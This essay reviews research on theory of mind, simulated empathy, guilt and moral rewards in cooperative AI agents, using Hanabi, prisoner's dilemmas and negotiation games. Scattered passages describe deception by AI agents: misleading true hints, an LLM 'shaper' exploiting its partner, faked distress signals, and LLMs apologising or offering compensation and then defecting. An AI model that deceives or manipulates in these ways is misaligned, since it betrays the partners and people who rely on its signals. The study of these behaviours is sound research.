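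All players in Hanabi get the same score, so the game is not a social dilemma. If each of n agents receives the score S as its payoff, then u + λW equals S + λnS, which an agent maximises by maximising S, whatever its λ. Selfish and prosocial agents would therefore choose the same moves, and differences in score come from how well the agents play and understand each other.

### Working through one hint

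Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice tells Cathy that the rightmost of her five cards is red. Taken literally, the hint means only that this card is red and the other four are not. A Hanabi deck has ten red cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Three of them are on the stack. If Cathy can see no others, seven remain. Two of those are 4s, which the stack needs next, so the chance that she can safely play the card is 2 in 7, or 29 per cent.

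Hints are scarce, though, and Alice would be unlikely to give one about a card that Cathy couldn't play. An experienced player would conclude that the card is a red 4. A TomAbd agent reaches the same conclusion by taking Alice's point of view. Cathy's beliefs are a small logic program containing facts she has observed and rules about the game, for example that a card is playable if its rank is one above the top of its stack. She saves a copy of this program, then replaces the original with her estimate of Alice's. Using other rules about who can see what, she keeps Bob's cards in the estimate and removes Alice's own. The estimate has gaps because Alice can see Cathy's hand but Cathy can't.

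Cathy then looks for facts that would fill those gaps and explain the hint. All the agents choose their actions using the same ordered list of rules, which they all know. Suppose one rule is to give a colour hint when it points to a playable card. With the red stack at 3, this rule explains Alice's hint only if the card is a 4. Logicians call this abduction, which means reasoning from a result back to a condition that would explain it. Its conclusions can be wrong, because different conditions can produce the same result.

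For this reason, Cathy checks each explanation against her estimate of Alice's beliefs and against her own. She removes from it anything she already knew and rejects explanations that contradict what she knows. If an earlier hint had told her that the card was not a 4, she would reject this explanation. She then restores her own beliefs and adds a constraint that rules out every rank except 4. On her turn, the rule for playing playable cards applies, so she plays the card. Once she has seen it, she deletes the constraint.

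If several explanations remain possible, she keeps them all. Suppose she knows that a card is a 3, and a teammate's earlier move makes sense only if the card is blue or white. If the blue and white stacks both stand at 2, she can play the card without knowing its colour. By default, a TomAbd agent acts on a rule only if every remaining possibility leads to the same action. This is very cautious, since the agent does not play even a card that is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

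### Models of other agents' models

When Cathy estimates Alice's beliefs, she uses first-order theory of mind. Second-order theory of mind goes one level deeper, for example when Alice considers what Cathy will think Alice meant by a hint. TomAbd handles both with the same operation. If T(C) stands for Cathy's beliefs, her estimates are:

- T(C, A) = everything that, according to T(C), Alice believes
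- T(C, A, B) = everything that, according to T(C, A), Bob believes

The agent can repeat this to any depth. It builds each estimate only when it needs it, which saves a lot of memory. In a five-player team, an agent that stored every estimate would have to keep 4 at the first order, 16 at the second and 64 at the third.

The estimates also become less complete with depth. In an earlier version of the model (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022, *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*), an agent can attribute a fact to someone else only if it knows the fact itself. Anything that only Alice can see is therefore missing from T(C, A), and T(C, A, B) can only be smaller. Montes and colleagues cite game-theoretic work in which first- and second-order reasoning gave a clear advantage and deeper levels did not. The Hanabi experiments use only first-order reasoning,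 and they leave open whether going deeper would be worth the extra uncertainty and computation.

### How much the inference adds

The researchers ran 500 games for each team size with the inference switched on, and repeated them with the same shuffled decks and the inference switched off. Every player was a TomAbd agent using a strategy based on beginner-level conventions that online Hanabi players have developed.

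| Players | Score without inference | Score with inference | Points per hint without | Points per hint with | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 18.0 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 88% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 89% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 14.4 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 91% |

Points per hint measures how efficiently a team communicates. A player who takes hints literally needs two to identify a card, one for colour and one for rank, which gives a benchmark of 0.5. On average, teams scored below this benchmark without inference and above it with inference.

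The last column shows how much closer the agents' explanations brought them to knowing their own cards. If an agent gives probability p to a card's true identity, its distance from the truth is −log₂₅ p. The distance is 1 when all 25 combinations of colour and rank seem equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain and right. In the example, Cathy's distance is 0.39 with the literal hint alone and 0 after the inference. The percentages show how much the explanations reduced the distance that remained after a move.

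Inferred information made up only 15 to 19 per cent of the information agents gained, but Montes and colleagues attribute 28 to 38 per cent of the score to it. They assume that each unit of observed information earned as many points as in the matching game without inference, and credit the remaining points to inference. This probably overstates the contribution of inference. A card's colour and rank are worth more together than separately, so an inferred rank is often valuable only because a hint has already supplied the colour.

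The comparison also favours inference because both versions of the team followed the same conventions, which people developed for players who read intentions into hints. With inference switched off, agents still gave hints that relied on such reading, but their teammates could not interpret them. A team whose conventions suited literal hints would probably have done better than the comparison team.

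Inference may also have caused some errors. In two-player games, the standard deviation of the scores was 5.9 with inference and 2.9 without it. A few games that scored 0 because agents misread hints would produce such a spread.

TomAbd scores far below the best Hanabi software, which averages up to 24.6 points by combining learning with coded rules. TomAbd was meant to provide a general way of reasoning about others rather than a record score. Rule-based agents may also suit human partners better. Montes and colleagues cite a study in which people found reinforcement-learning teammates less reliable and harder to understand than rule-based ones.

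### Language models playing Hanabi

A TomAbd agent is programmed with its teammates' strategy, whereas a language model has to work out what a partner is doing. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, measured how well 14 models did this in five-player teams. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint. The receiver wrote its own interpretation, and another language model later compared the three statements. The first-order score measures how well the receiver's interpretation matched the reason for the hint. The second-order score measures how well the hinter's prediction matched the receiver's interpretation.

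Models with higher first-order scores also did better in the game, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on first-order theory of mind, but with only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could be chance. More capable models might also do better on every measure, which could explain both correlations. Understanding hints is not enough to play well. Llama 3.3 70B had a higher first-order score than Qwen3-30B (82 against 73 out of 100) but a lower game score (7 against 20 out of 100).

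The best model in that test, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 out of 100, or 7.5 on Hanabi's usual scale. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) got 14.2 from pairs of the same model with a simple prompt, and found that its scores did not fall in larger teams as most other models' did. Scores therefore depend heavily on the set-up. They tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. TomAbd is in the same range as those models, although its scoring was harsher, because a team that lost all its lives got 0 instead of keeping its points as in Ramesh's experiment.

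The agents were particularly weak at keeping track of what everyone knew. In one condition, the game software listed what each player could deduce about their own cards. In another, the agents had to make these deductions themselves and carry them forward in notes. Without the software's help, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, has a similar weakness. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested it in repeated hide-and-seek, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. The opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could read directly. When they gave GPT-5.4 these beliefs, the share of decisions in which it picked the best action rose from 67 to 96 per cent, in a small test of 54 decisions. When the model had to infer the beliefs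 from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. Fine-tuning made the smaller Qwen2.5-7B much better at the game, but its forecasts of the opponent's moves were still worse than always answering 50 per cent, so good play doesn't prove that a model is tracking beliefs.

Ramesh and colleagues also found signs that cooperative skill carries over to new partners and tasks. Adding one Grok-3 Mini agent to a team of weaker o4-mini agents raised the five-player score by about 1.7 points, whereas specialised reinforcement-learning agents often do badly with unfamiliar partners. They then trained a small Qwen3 model on ratings of Hanabi moves, which raised its Hanabi score by 7.5 points. The training also helped in another game that players win or lose together, in which ten agents choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's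 guesses. Teams of the trained model won about 72 per cent of these games, up from 61.

### From understanding to cooperation

TomAbd gives an agent cognitive empathy but not affective empathy, since a teammate's misfortune changes only the agent's beliefs. The 2022 version explicitly assumes that all agents follow a shared strategy and expect no gain from free-riding, and the same inference becomes a weakness when that assumption doesn't hold.

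Suppose Alice earned a private bonus whenever the team lost a life. She could give Cathy the same hint when Cathy's card is a red 1. The hint would be true, but Cathy would take the card for a red 4 and play it, and the team would lose a life. Cathy's consistency checks would not catch the mistake, because a red 4 fits everything she knows. If she had taken the hint literally, she would have kept the card. Alice would need second-order theory of mind to predict the mistake. Other researchers have built logic-based agents that use theory of mind to deceive.

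Montes and colleagues suggest that an agent could accept explanations only when it trusts the teammate enough. Deciding whom to trust also takes some perspective-taking, because to judge a partner's record fairly, an agent must consider what the partner knew at the time.

The ultimatum game gives some evidence of how theory of mind affects agents' behaviour when their interests conflict. One player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) used a version in which a rejection leads to a new offer and both players get nothing after five rejections. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also had agents play without reasoning, reason step by step, or reason about their own beliefs and intentions, the other player's, or both. They ran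 2,700 games across six models.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each agent's behaviour was from a norm, based on experiments with people, for someone with its assigned attitude. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, proposers came closest to the norm when they reasoned about the other player, and responders accepted more appropriate offers when they reasoned about both sides. But reasoning about both sides made responders' rejections less appropriate, and proposers did almost as well with no reasoning. Most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared in a stricter analysis that allowed for similarities between repeated games, while the effects of the assigned attitudes largely remained.

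These norms do not measure cooperation, because a greedy proposer meets its norm by demanding at least 70 per cent of the money. Such an agent can get closer to the norm by treating its partner worse. Theory of mind also did not make greedy agents generous. They opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games across all the reasoning methods.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied a related skill, influencing what another agent learns. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, played repeated games. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated five times. Its training therefore rewarded moves that changed the partner's later behaviour in the shaper's favour. This is not a direct test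 of theory of mind, because the shaper never has to state what its partner believes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners learned to defect against each other, while the shaper taught its partner to behave in ways the shaper could exploit. It also exploited its partner in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. In the stag hunt and a cooperative variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the same training method led to better coordination and higher social welfare. The shaper was maximising its own payoff in all of these games, and its partner benefited only when helping it was profitable for the shaper.

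## Simulated shared distress and guilt

An agent that understands its partner perfectly may still have no reason to help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what would give an agent that reason. Their agents have to keep their own energy near a fixed level, and in the simplest set-up only one of them has food. That agent kept the food when it could only see that its partner was starving, but learned to share when the partner's shortage also counted as its own. Other researchers have given agents a form of guilt, a penalty that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. In all this work, "distress" and "guilt" are numbers in a program that change what an agent does, and none of the studies shows that an agent feels anything.

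### Rewards for staying near a set point

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. A homeostatic agent has an internal variable, such as energy, and a set point for it. The drive D measures how far the variable is from the set point, and the agent's reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its drive:

r = β(D before − D after)

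Here β is a constant that scales the reward. A hungry agent gains reward by eating, loses reward as its energy runs down, and gets no reward when its energy stays the same.

The simplest environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Energy is either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3. At each step, an agent called the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner, which has no actions of its own. Food sets the receiver's energy to high. Without food, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

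| Condition | Energy levels it observes | Drive used for its reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its own | Own drive |
| Cognitive empathy | Its own and the Partner's | Own drive |
| Affective empathy | Its own | Own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive |
| Full empathy | Its own and the Partner's | Own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive |

When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food exposes the Possessor to a 10 per cent chance of going hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.3. Under cognitive empathy it gets nothing in return, so it eats even though it is not hungry. Under full empathy, passing also lowers the Partner's drive by about 2.9. Half of that reduction counts towards the Possessor's reward, so passing is clearly better. If both agents have low energy, the Possessor does better by feeding itself first.

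Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling. Counting half of the Partner's drive is equivalent to a prosociality weight of λ = 1, which was only the break-even point in the opening prisoner's dilemma. It is more than enough here because food helps a hungry Partner far more than giving it up hurts a well-fed Possessor. By the one-step calculation above, counting a tenth of the Partner's drive would be enough.

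### Helping in three environments

Yoshida and Man also tested the four conditions in two environments where agents move around. One is a grid of five squares in a row. The Partner cannot leave the left end, and the food is at the right end. To help, the Possessor has to fetch food and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

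In the two-dimensional field, both agents can move, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until the other feeds it, and occasional accidents put a healthy agent in this state.

In all three environments, agents with no empathy or only cognitive empathy did not learn to help, and episodes stayed short, while agents with affective or full empathy kept themselves and their partners alive much longer. In one sequence from the field environment, an agent collected food and brought it to a partner that could no longer move.

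Agents did target their help better when they could observe the other's state. In the food-sharing game, the Possessor with affective empathy could not see when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often. With full empathy, it was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

This result is limited because the experiments gave selfish agents little or no reason to help. In the food-sharing game and the grid, the Partner can never return a favour, so a selfish Possessor gains nothing by helping, however well it learns. The Partner's collapse ends the episode, but a Possessor at its set point earns no reward per step, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. Agents can rescue each other only in the field, where each has an accident about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far ahead is worth almost nothing. The experiments show that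 observing another agent's need isn't enough to make a selfish agent help when helping doesn't benefit it, but they do not rule out cooperation between selfish agents that can reciprocate, as in CoopEval's repeated games.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the result in a hand-built controller small enough to solve exactly. In a one-step food-sharing task, the Possessor switched from eating to passing when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91. Passing left the Possessor with energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Helping stopped when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed in a wrong reading of the partner's energy.

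Coupling was also not always enough to produce a rescue. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch the food, a coupling weight of 0.25 led to a rescue when agents used energy slowly, but no weight up to 1 did when they used it faster.

Sanyal argues that this differs from simply adding a bonus for the partner's welfare, because the partner's distress acts through the agent's own regulation. The difference seems small to me as described, since the planner's score directly penalises the combined distress of both agents. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy, consciousness or moral status.

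### Inferring a partner's state from its signals

In these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then had the Possessor estimate it instead. Each agent displays an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from its energy. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and adds half of the Partner's estimated drive to its own.

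The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid, averaged over 20 runs. For comparison, Yoshida and Man left some decoders untrained, with random settings.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observes the raw expression | 356 | 368 |
| Cognitive, observes the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full, observes the raw expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
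| Full, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts 333 steps, so the agents with cognitive empathy did about as badly as if they had ignored the Partner. Under full empathy, training the decoder more than doubled survival. Under affective empathy, the results varied too much between runs to be sure of a difference.

Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoders to help, and cannot fully explain why they did. One possibility is that an untrained decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, which gives the Possessor something to respond to.

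The decoder relies on both agents using the same network to turn energy into expressions, much as animals of one species might share facial expressions. An agent from another developer could show the same five numbers when full that this one shows when starving. Yoshida and Man did not test such a pair, though Sanyal's agent stopped helping when it received the wrong signal.

Agents in this model also cannot control their expressions. If they could, a partner could look hungry all the time, and a coupled agent would keep feeding it. A coupled agent might also lower its drive with less effort by ignoring the display than by helping, but none of the environments offers that option. Similar questions arise when language models respond to another model's apparent distress.

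### Envy, guilt and preferred shares

Earlier reinforcement-learning researchers had also built social preferences into rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from behavioural economics that lowers an agent's reward whenever rewards are unequal. For two agents with rewards r₁ and r₂, the first agent's utility is:

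U₁ = r₁ − α × max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β × max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

The α and β terms are simple models of envy and guilt, respectively. In the opening prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives 3 − 3β, so an agent with β above 1/3 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. It still defects against a defector, whereas an agent with a large enough λ cooperates with anyone.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two longer games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Groups with the guilt term settled on two regular cleaners and collected far more apples. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, and envy worked better. A single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining the others, though the fines destroyed much of the benefit. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable",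 because guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) instead gave each agent a preferred split of rewards between itself and others, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, and at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average. The agent loses reward as the actual split moves away from its target. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so equally low rewards meet a 45° target as well as equally high ones do. Only the agent's ordinary reward favours the higher ones.

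Later work varied and combined these preferences. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) found that agents that prefer different splits of reward learn meaningfully different behaviour. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combined a preference for fairness with a weight on others' rewards and reported more mutual cooperation. Researchers have also begun to train language models on moral rewards.

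### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (*Journal of the Royal Society Interface*), Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) treat guilt as an agent's response to its own defection, regardless of which agent ends up better off. They ask whether agents with this response can survive among agents without it. An earlier version, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), describes the full model.

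Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b, which is 2 in the example below. A guilt-prone agent defects in the first round, loses γ to guilt, and may then switch to cooperation. An agent with non-social guilt does this whatever its partner is like, while one with social guilt does so only if its partner also shows guilt after defecting. Social guilt lowers the agent's payoff by a further γₛ because finding out about the partner takes effort.

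The table shows what five of the model's six strategies earn over ten rounds when γ = 2 and γₛ = 0.1. A "guilty defector" incurs the guilt cost every round but never changes its behaviour. The sixth strategy is a guilty defector with social guilt.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a guiltless defector | Against a guilty defector | Against non-social guilt | Against social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
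| Cooperator | 10 | −10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| Guiltless defector | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Guilty defector | 0 | −20 | −20 | −2 | −2 |
| Non-social guilt | 9 | −11 | −11 | 7 | 7 |
| Social guilt | 8.9 | −1 | −11.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A guiltless defector gains a payoff of 18 from an agent with non-social guilt, which defects in the first round and then cooperates for the next nine. The defector gains nothing from an agent with social guilt, which keeps defecting because it sees no guilt in its partner. Making an agent's guilt conditional on its partner's guilt therefore limits the agent's loss to the payoff it gives up to check for that guilt.

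### When guilt survives

To compare two strategies, Cimpeanu and colleagues ask which earns more in a population split evenly between them. For ten rounds and b = 2, social guilt has to satisfy two conditions:

- It beats guiltless defectors if γ + 11γₛ < 9, so guilt and checking must not cost too much.
- It beats guilty defectors if γ > 1 + γₛ/9, so guilt must cost slightly more than cooperating does.

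The lower limit exists because weak guilt doesn't deter defection. At γ = 0.5, a guilty defector gains more by exploiting reformed partners than it loses through guilt. Guilt is in effect a fine the agent imposes on itself, and the limit is close to the threshold for the fine in the opening section.

With γₛ = 0.1, both conditions hold for guilt costs from about 1 to 7.9. But social guilt can still lose to other cooperative strategies. Agents with non-social guilt earn slightly more because they lose no payoff to checking, and unconditional cooperators earn more because they lose none to guilt. Once either strategy replaces social guilt, guiltless defectors can exploit it and take over.

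Population structure determines how much this matters. Agents copy more successful agents, and the larger the gap in payoffs, the more likely they are to copy. When every agent can interact with every other, social guilt did best with a guilt cost of about 1 and a low checking cost, and non-social guilt never became established.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each played with and copied only its four neighbours. When b was 2 and checking costs were low, social guilt dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8, nearly the whole range the two conditions allow. Cooperative agents form clusters, so defectors can exploit only those at the edges. In networks where a few agents have very many connections, even non-social guilt became common when b was 4.

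Some of this cooperation would have arisen without guilt. Clusters protect ordinary cooperators too, and on the lattice with b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs. Because the simulations start with equal numbers of all six strategies, they show whether guilt can persist and spread but not how it might first appear.

### Faked remorse

In this model, an agent that gives up payoff to check its partner's guilt always gets the right answer. None of the six strategies displays guilt without giving up payoff for it. An agent that did would earn 18 from a partner with social guilt, the same amount that a guiltless defector earns from a partner with non-social guilt.

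*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes fakers of this kind. The payoffs are the same as in the opening prisoner's dilemma. Agents occasionally defect by accident. Guilt-prone agents apologise for their accidents, accept apologies and return to cooperation, while fakers apologise and defect again. If partners always believed them, fakers would get 3 per round minus whatever they gave up to apologise, compared with about 2 for guilt-prone agents. Apologising would therefore have to reduce a faker's payoff by more than 1 to keep fakers out.

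An apology cost deters fakers more than honest agents because fakers incur it after every defection, but it also reduces the payoff of guilt for honest agents. When fakers succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt was most likely to evolve with an apology cost of 0.4. At 90 per cent, the best cost was 0.2, and when fakes were easier to spot than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve.

In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Rosenstock says that it is "basically free" for a chatbot to apologise, and asks what an AI could verifiably lose other than actual money.

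In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies by four recent models predict cooperation. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each apologise, and then asked for its next move. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. The table covers cases where the apologising agent had defected against a cooperator.

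| Model | Cooperated after a free apology | Partner cooperated after a free apology | Offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate, although its partner often didn't. Mistral's apologies were a much weaker sign. After mutual defection, Mistral always offered compensation but then cooperated only 30 per cent of the time, much like the guilty defector in Cimpeanu's model. Paying compensation didn't make Claude's apologies more reliable either. Both agents cooperated in 56 per cent of cases when Claude apologised without compensation, compared with 21 per cent when it paid.

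These are associations, because the models chose when to apologise and compensate. The compensation was also weaker than a real payment because, although it changed the penalties shown to the agents, the experiment ended after the next move and the points had no further use.

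## Training language models on moral rewards

In Cimpeanu's simulations, guilt lowers an agent's payoff when it defects. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used a similar penalty to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The rewards encoded a moral principle, and the model learned to follow it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even after earlier training had made the model selfish. How well such training carries over to real tasks depends heavily on what the developer trains the model on. An agent trained only to maximise everyone's payoff is easy to exploit.

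### Duty and welfare as rewards

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model small enough to run on individual devices. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other player got 0. The prompt contained meaningless names for the two actions, both players' previous moves, and a question about which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". The moral rewards therefore trained the model to act against its instructions whenever the moral principle conflicted with getting the highest score.

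The model played either another copy that was also learning or a fixed strategy called tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's previous move. Tennant and colleagues also ran training against partners that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. They compared these rewards:

- **Own payoff:** the agent's points in the game.
- **Duty:** −ξ if the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
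- **Welfare:** the agent's payoff plus the partner's.
- **Own payoff and duty:** the agent's points, minus ξ in the same case as under duty.

The table gives the rewards for one round with ξ = 3, the value used in the experiments, when the partner cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent | Partner | Own payoff | Duty | Welfare | Own payoff and duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
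| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

A penalty above 1 outweighs the temptation to defect, as with the fine in the opening section. If the partner defected in the previous round, the duty reward is 0 in every row, so it neither penalises nor encourages retaliation. The combined reward favours retaliation by 1 point.

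The welfare reward does not depend on the partner's past moves. Cooperating adds 2 to the total payoff even against a partner that has defected in every round. An agent that maximises u + λW would also always cooperate in this game if λ were above 1/2.

### What the model learned

Models trained on the moral rewards learned strategies that matched those rewards, and models trained on their own payoff learned a selfish strategy. Tennant and colleagues then trained some models on their own payoff for the first half of training and on a moral reward for the second half. The moral reward could undo the selfish strategy, so developers may be able to correct a model that has already learned to defect.

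Some of the strategies also carried over to four other two-player games, including the stag hunt and Chicken. When the prompt contained no payoffs, the trained models chose almost at random. This suggests that they had not just learned to print one of the action names, though Tennant and colleagues found that the order of the names still influenced some choices. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model generalises, and that the method ignores the model's reasoning. The prompt did tell the model not to explain itself.

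Developers can also work out the moral answer in advance and train the model on it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, using a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The paper's moral agent, *homo moralis*, gives a weight of κ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and 1 − κ to its actual payoff. In the game above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to this agent and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, so it cooperates when κ exceeds 1/3. The threshold is the same against a defector. Such an agent can cooperate without directly weighing its partner's welfare.

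### Training an agent to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) test an agent trained on welfare against a selfish one. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, the agent with the better hand in rock-paper-scissors values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sees only its own hand. Both send one message and then state how many coins they want. If the coins always go to the agent that values them more, each agent averages 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and each averages 27.5.

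The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on each copy's own rewards, on the sum of both agents' rewards, or with a method called Advantage Alignment.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
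| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did almost as well as possible with each other. Against a selfish agent, they earned 10 points less than they would have by being selfish too.

Advantage Alignment makes an agent's treatment of its partner depend on how the game has gone. An action's advantage is how much better an agent does after taking it than it does on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ with

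A₁ + βγ × A₂ × S

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, S is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages (with recent ones counting more), β sets the strength of the new term and γ discounts the future. Suppose βγ = 1 and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent has been doing well and S = 2, the total is −1 + 6 = 5, so training makes the action more likely. If it has been doing badly and S = −2, the total is −7 and training discourages the action. The agent in effect learns to help its partner when things are going well and to stop when they aren't.

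The method assumes that partners tend to choose whatever gives them more reward, so the agent can influence them by rewarding and punishing them. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent plays without that access. The agent isn't prosocial, because it helps its partner only to improve its own results.

Without the extra term, agents became greedy in all three games that Piche and colleagues tested. Two of the eight training runs with the term also ended in greedy play. When they tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. The games also had only two players, which makes it clear whom to reward or punish.

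### Training one agent to persuade the others

On an open platform, a developer can't train everyone's agents. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained one agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among agents they had not modified. In their Red-Black Game, two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each team discusses its move before a majority vote. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds multiply these payoffs by 3, 5 and 10 respectively.

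The researchers had Kimi-K2, a larger model than Qwen3-14B, play 10,000 games with instructions to address its teammates' arguments and argue for cooperation. They kept examples that argued from collective welfare, removed any that argued for retaliation, and trained Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples. Adding one agent trained this way, called a "seed", to four ordinary Qwen agents raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. Groups of five seeds cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for groups of five agents given general reasoning training.

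Much of the effect came from the arguments. When the seed could only announce its vote, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 per cent. Messages without arguments can still raise cooperation in easier games, such as the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0 to 48.3 per cent with one-word messages.

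The approach assumes that partners will listen and can change their minds. Results varied with the story around the game. In one set of tests, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent when teams were requesting computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in a trade war. In teams of ten or fifteen, one seed brought cooperation to at least 98 per cent in both scenarios. When an ordinary agent replaced the seed after teams had reached high cooperation, the rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent. The seed's arguments may have had some lasting effect, but the remaining agents could also see that the previous round had gone well.

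Persuasion spread less easily when agents met in pairs. Hsing and colleagues used Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and can break promises when they trade. With no seeds, 35 per cent of dealings between ordinary agents ended in a trade. The figure was only 38 per cent when seeds replaced half the population, although it rose to 55 per cent late in the simulation.

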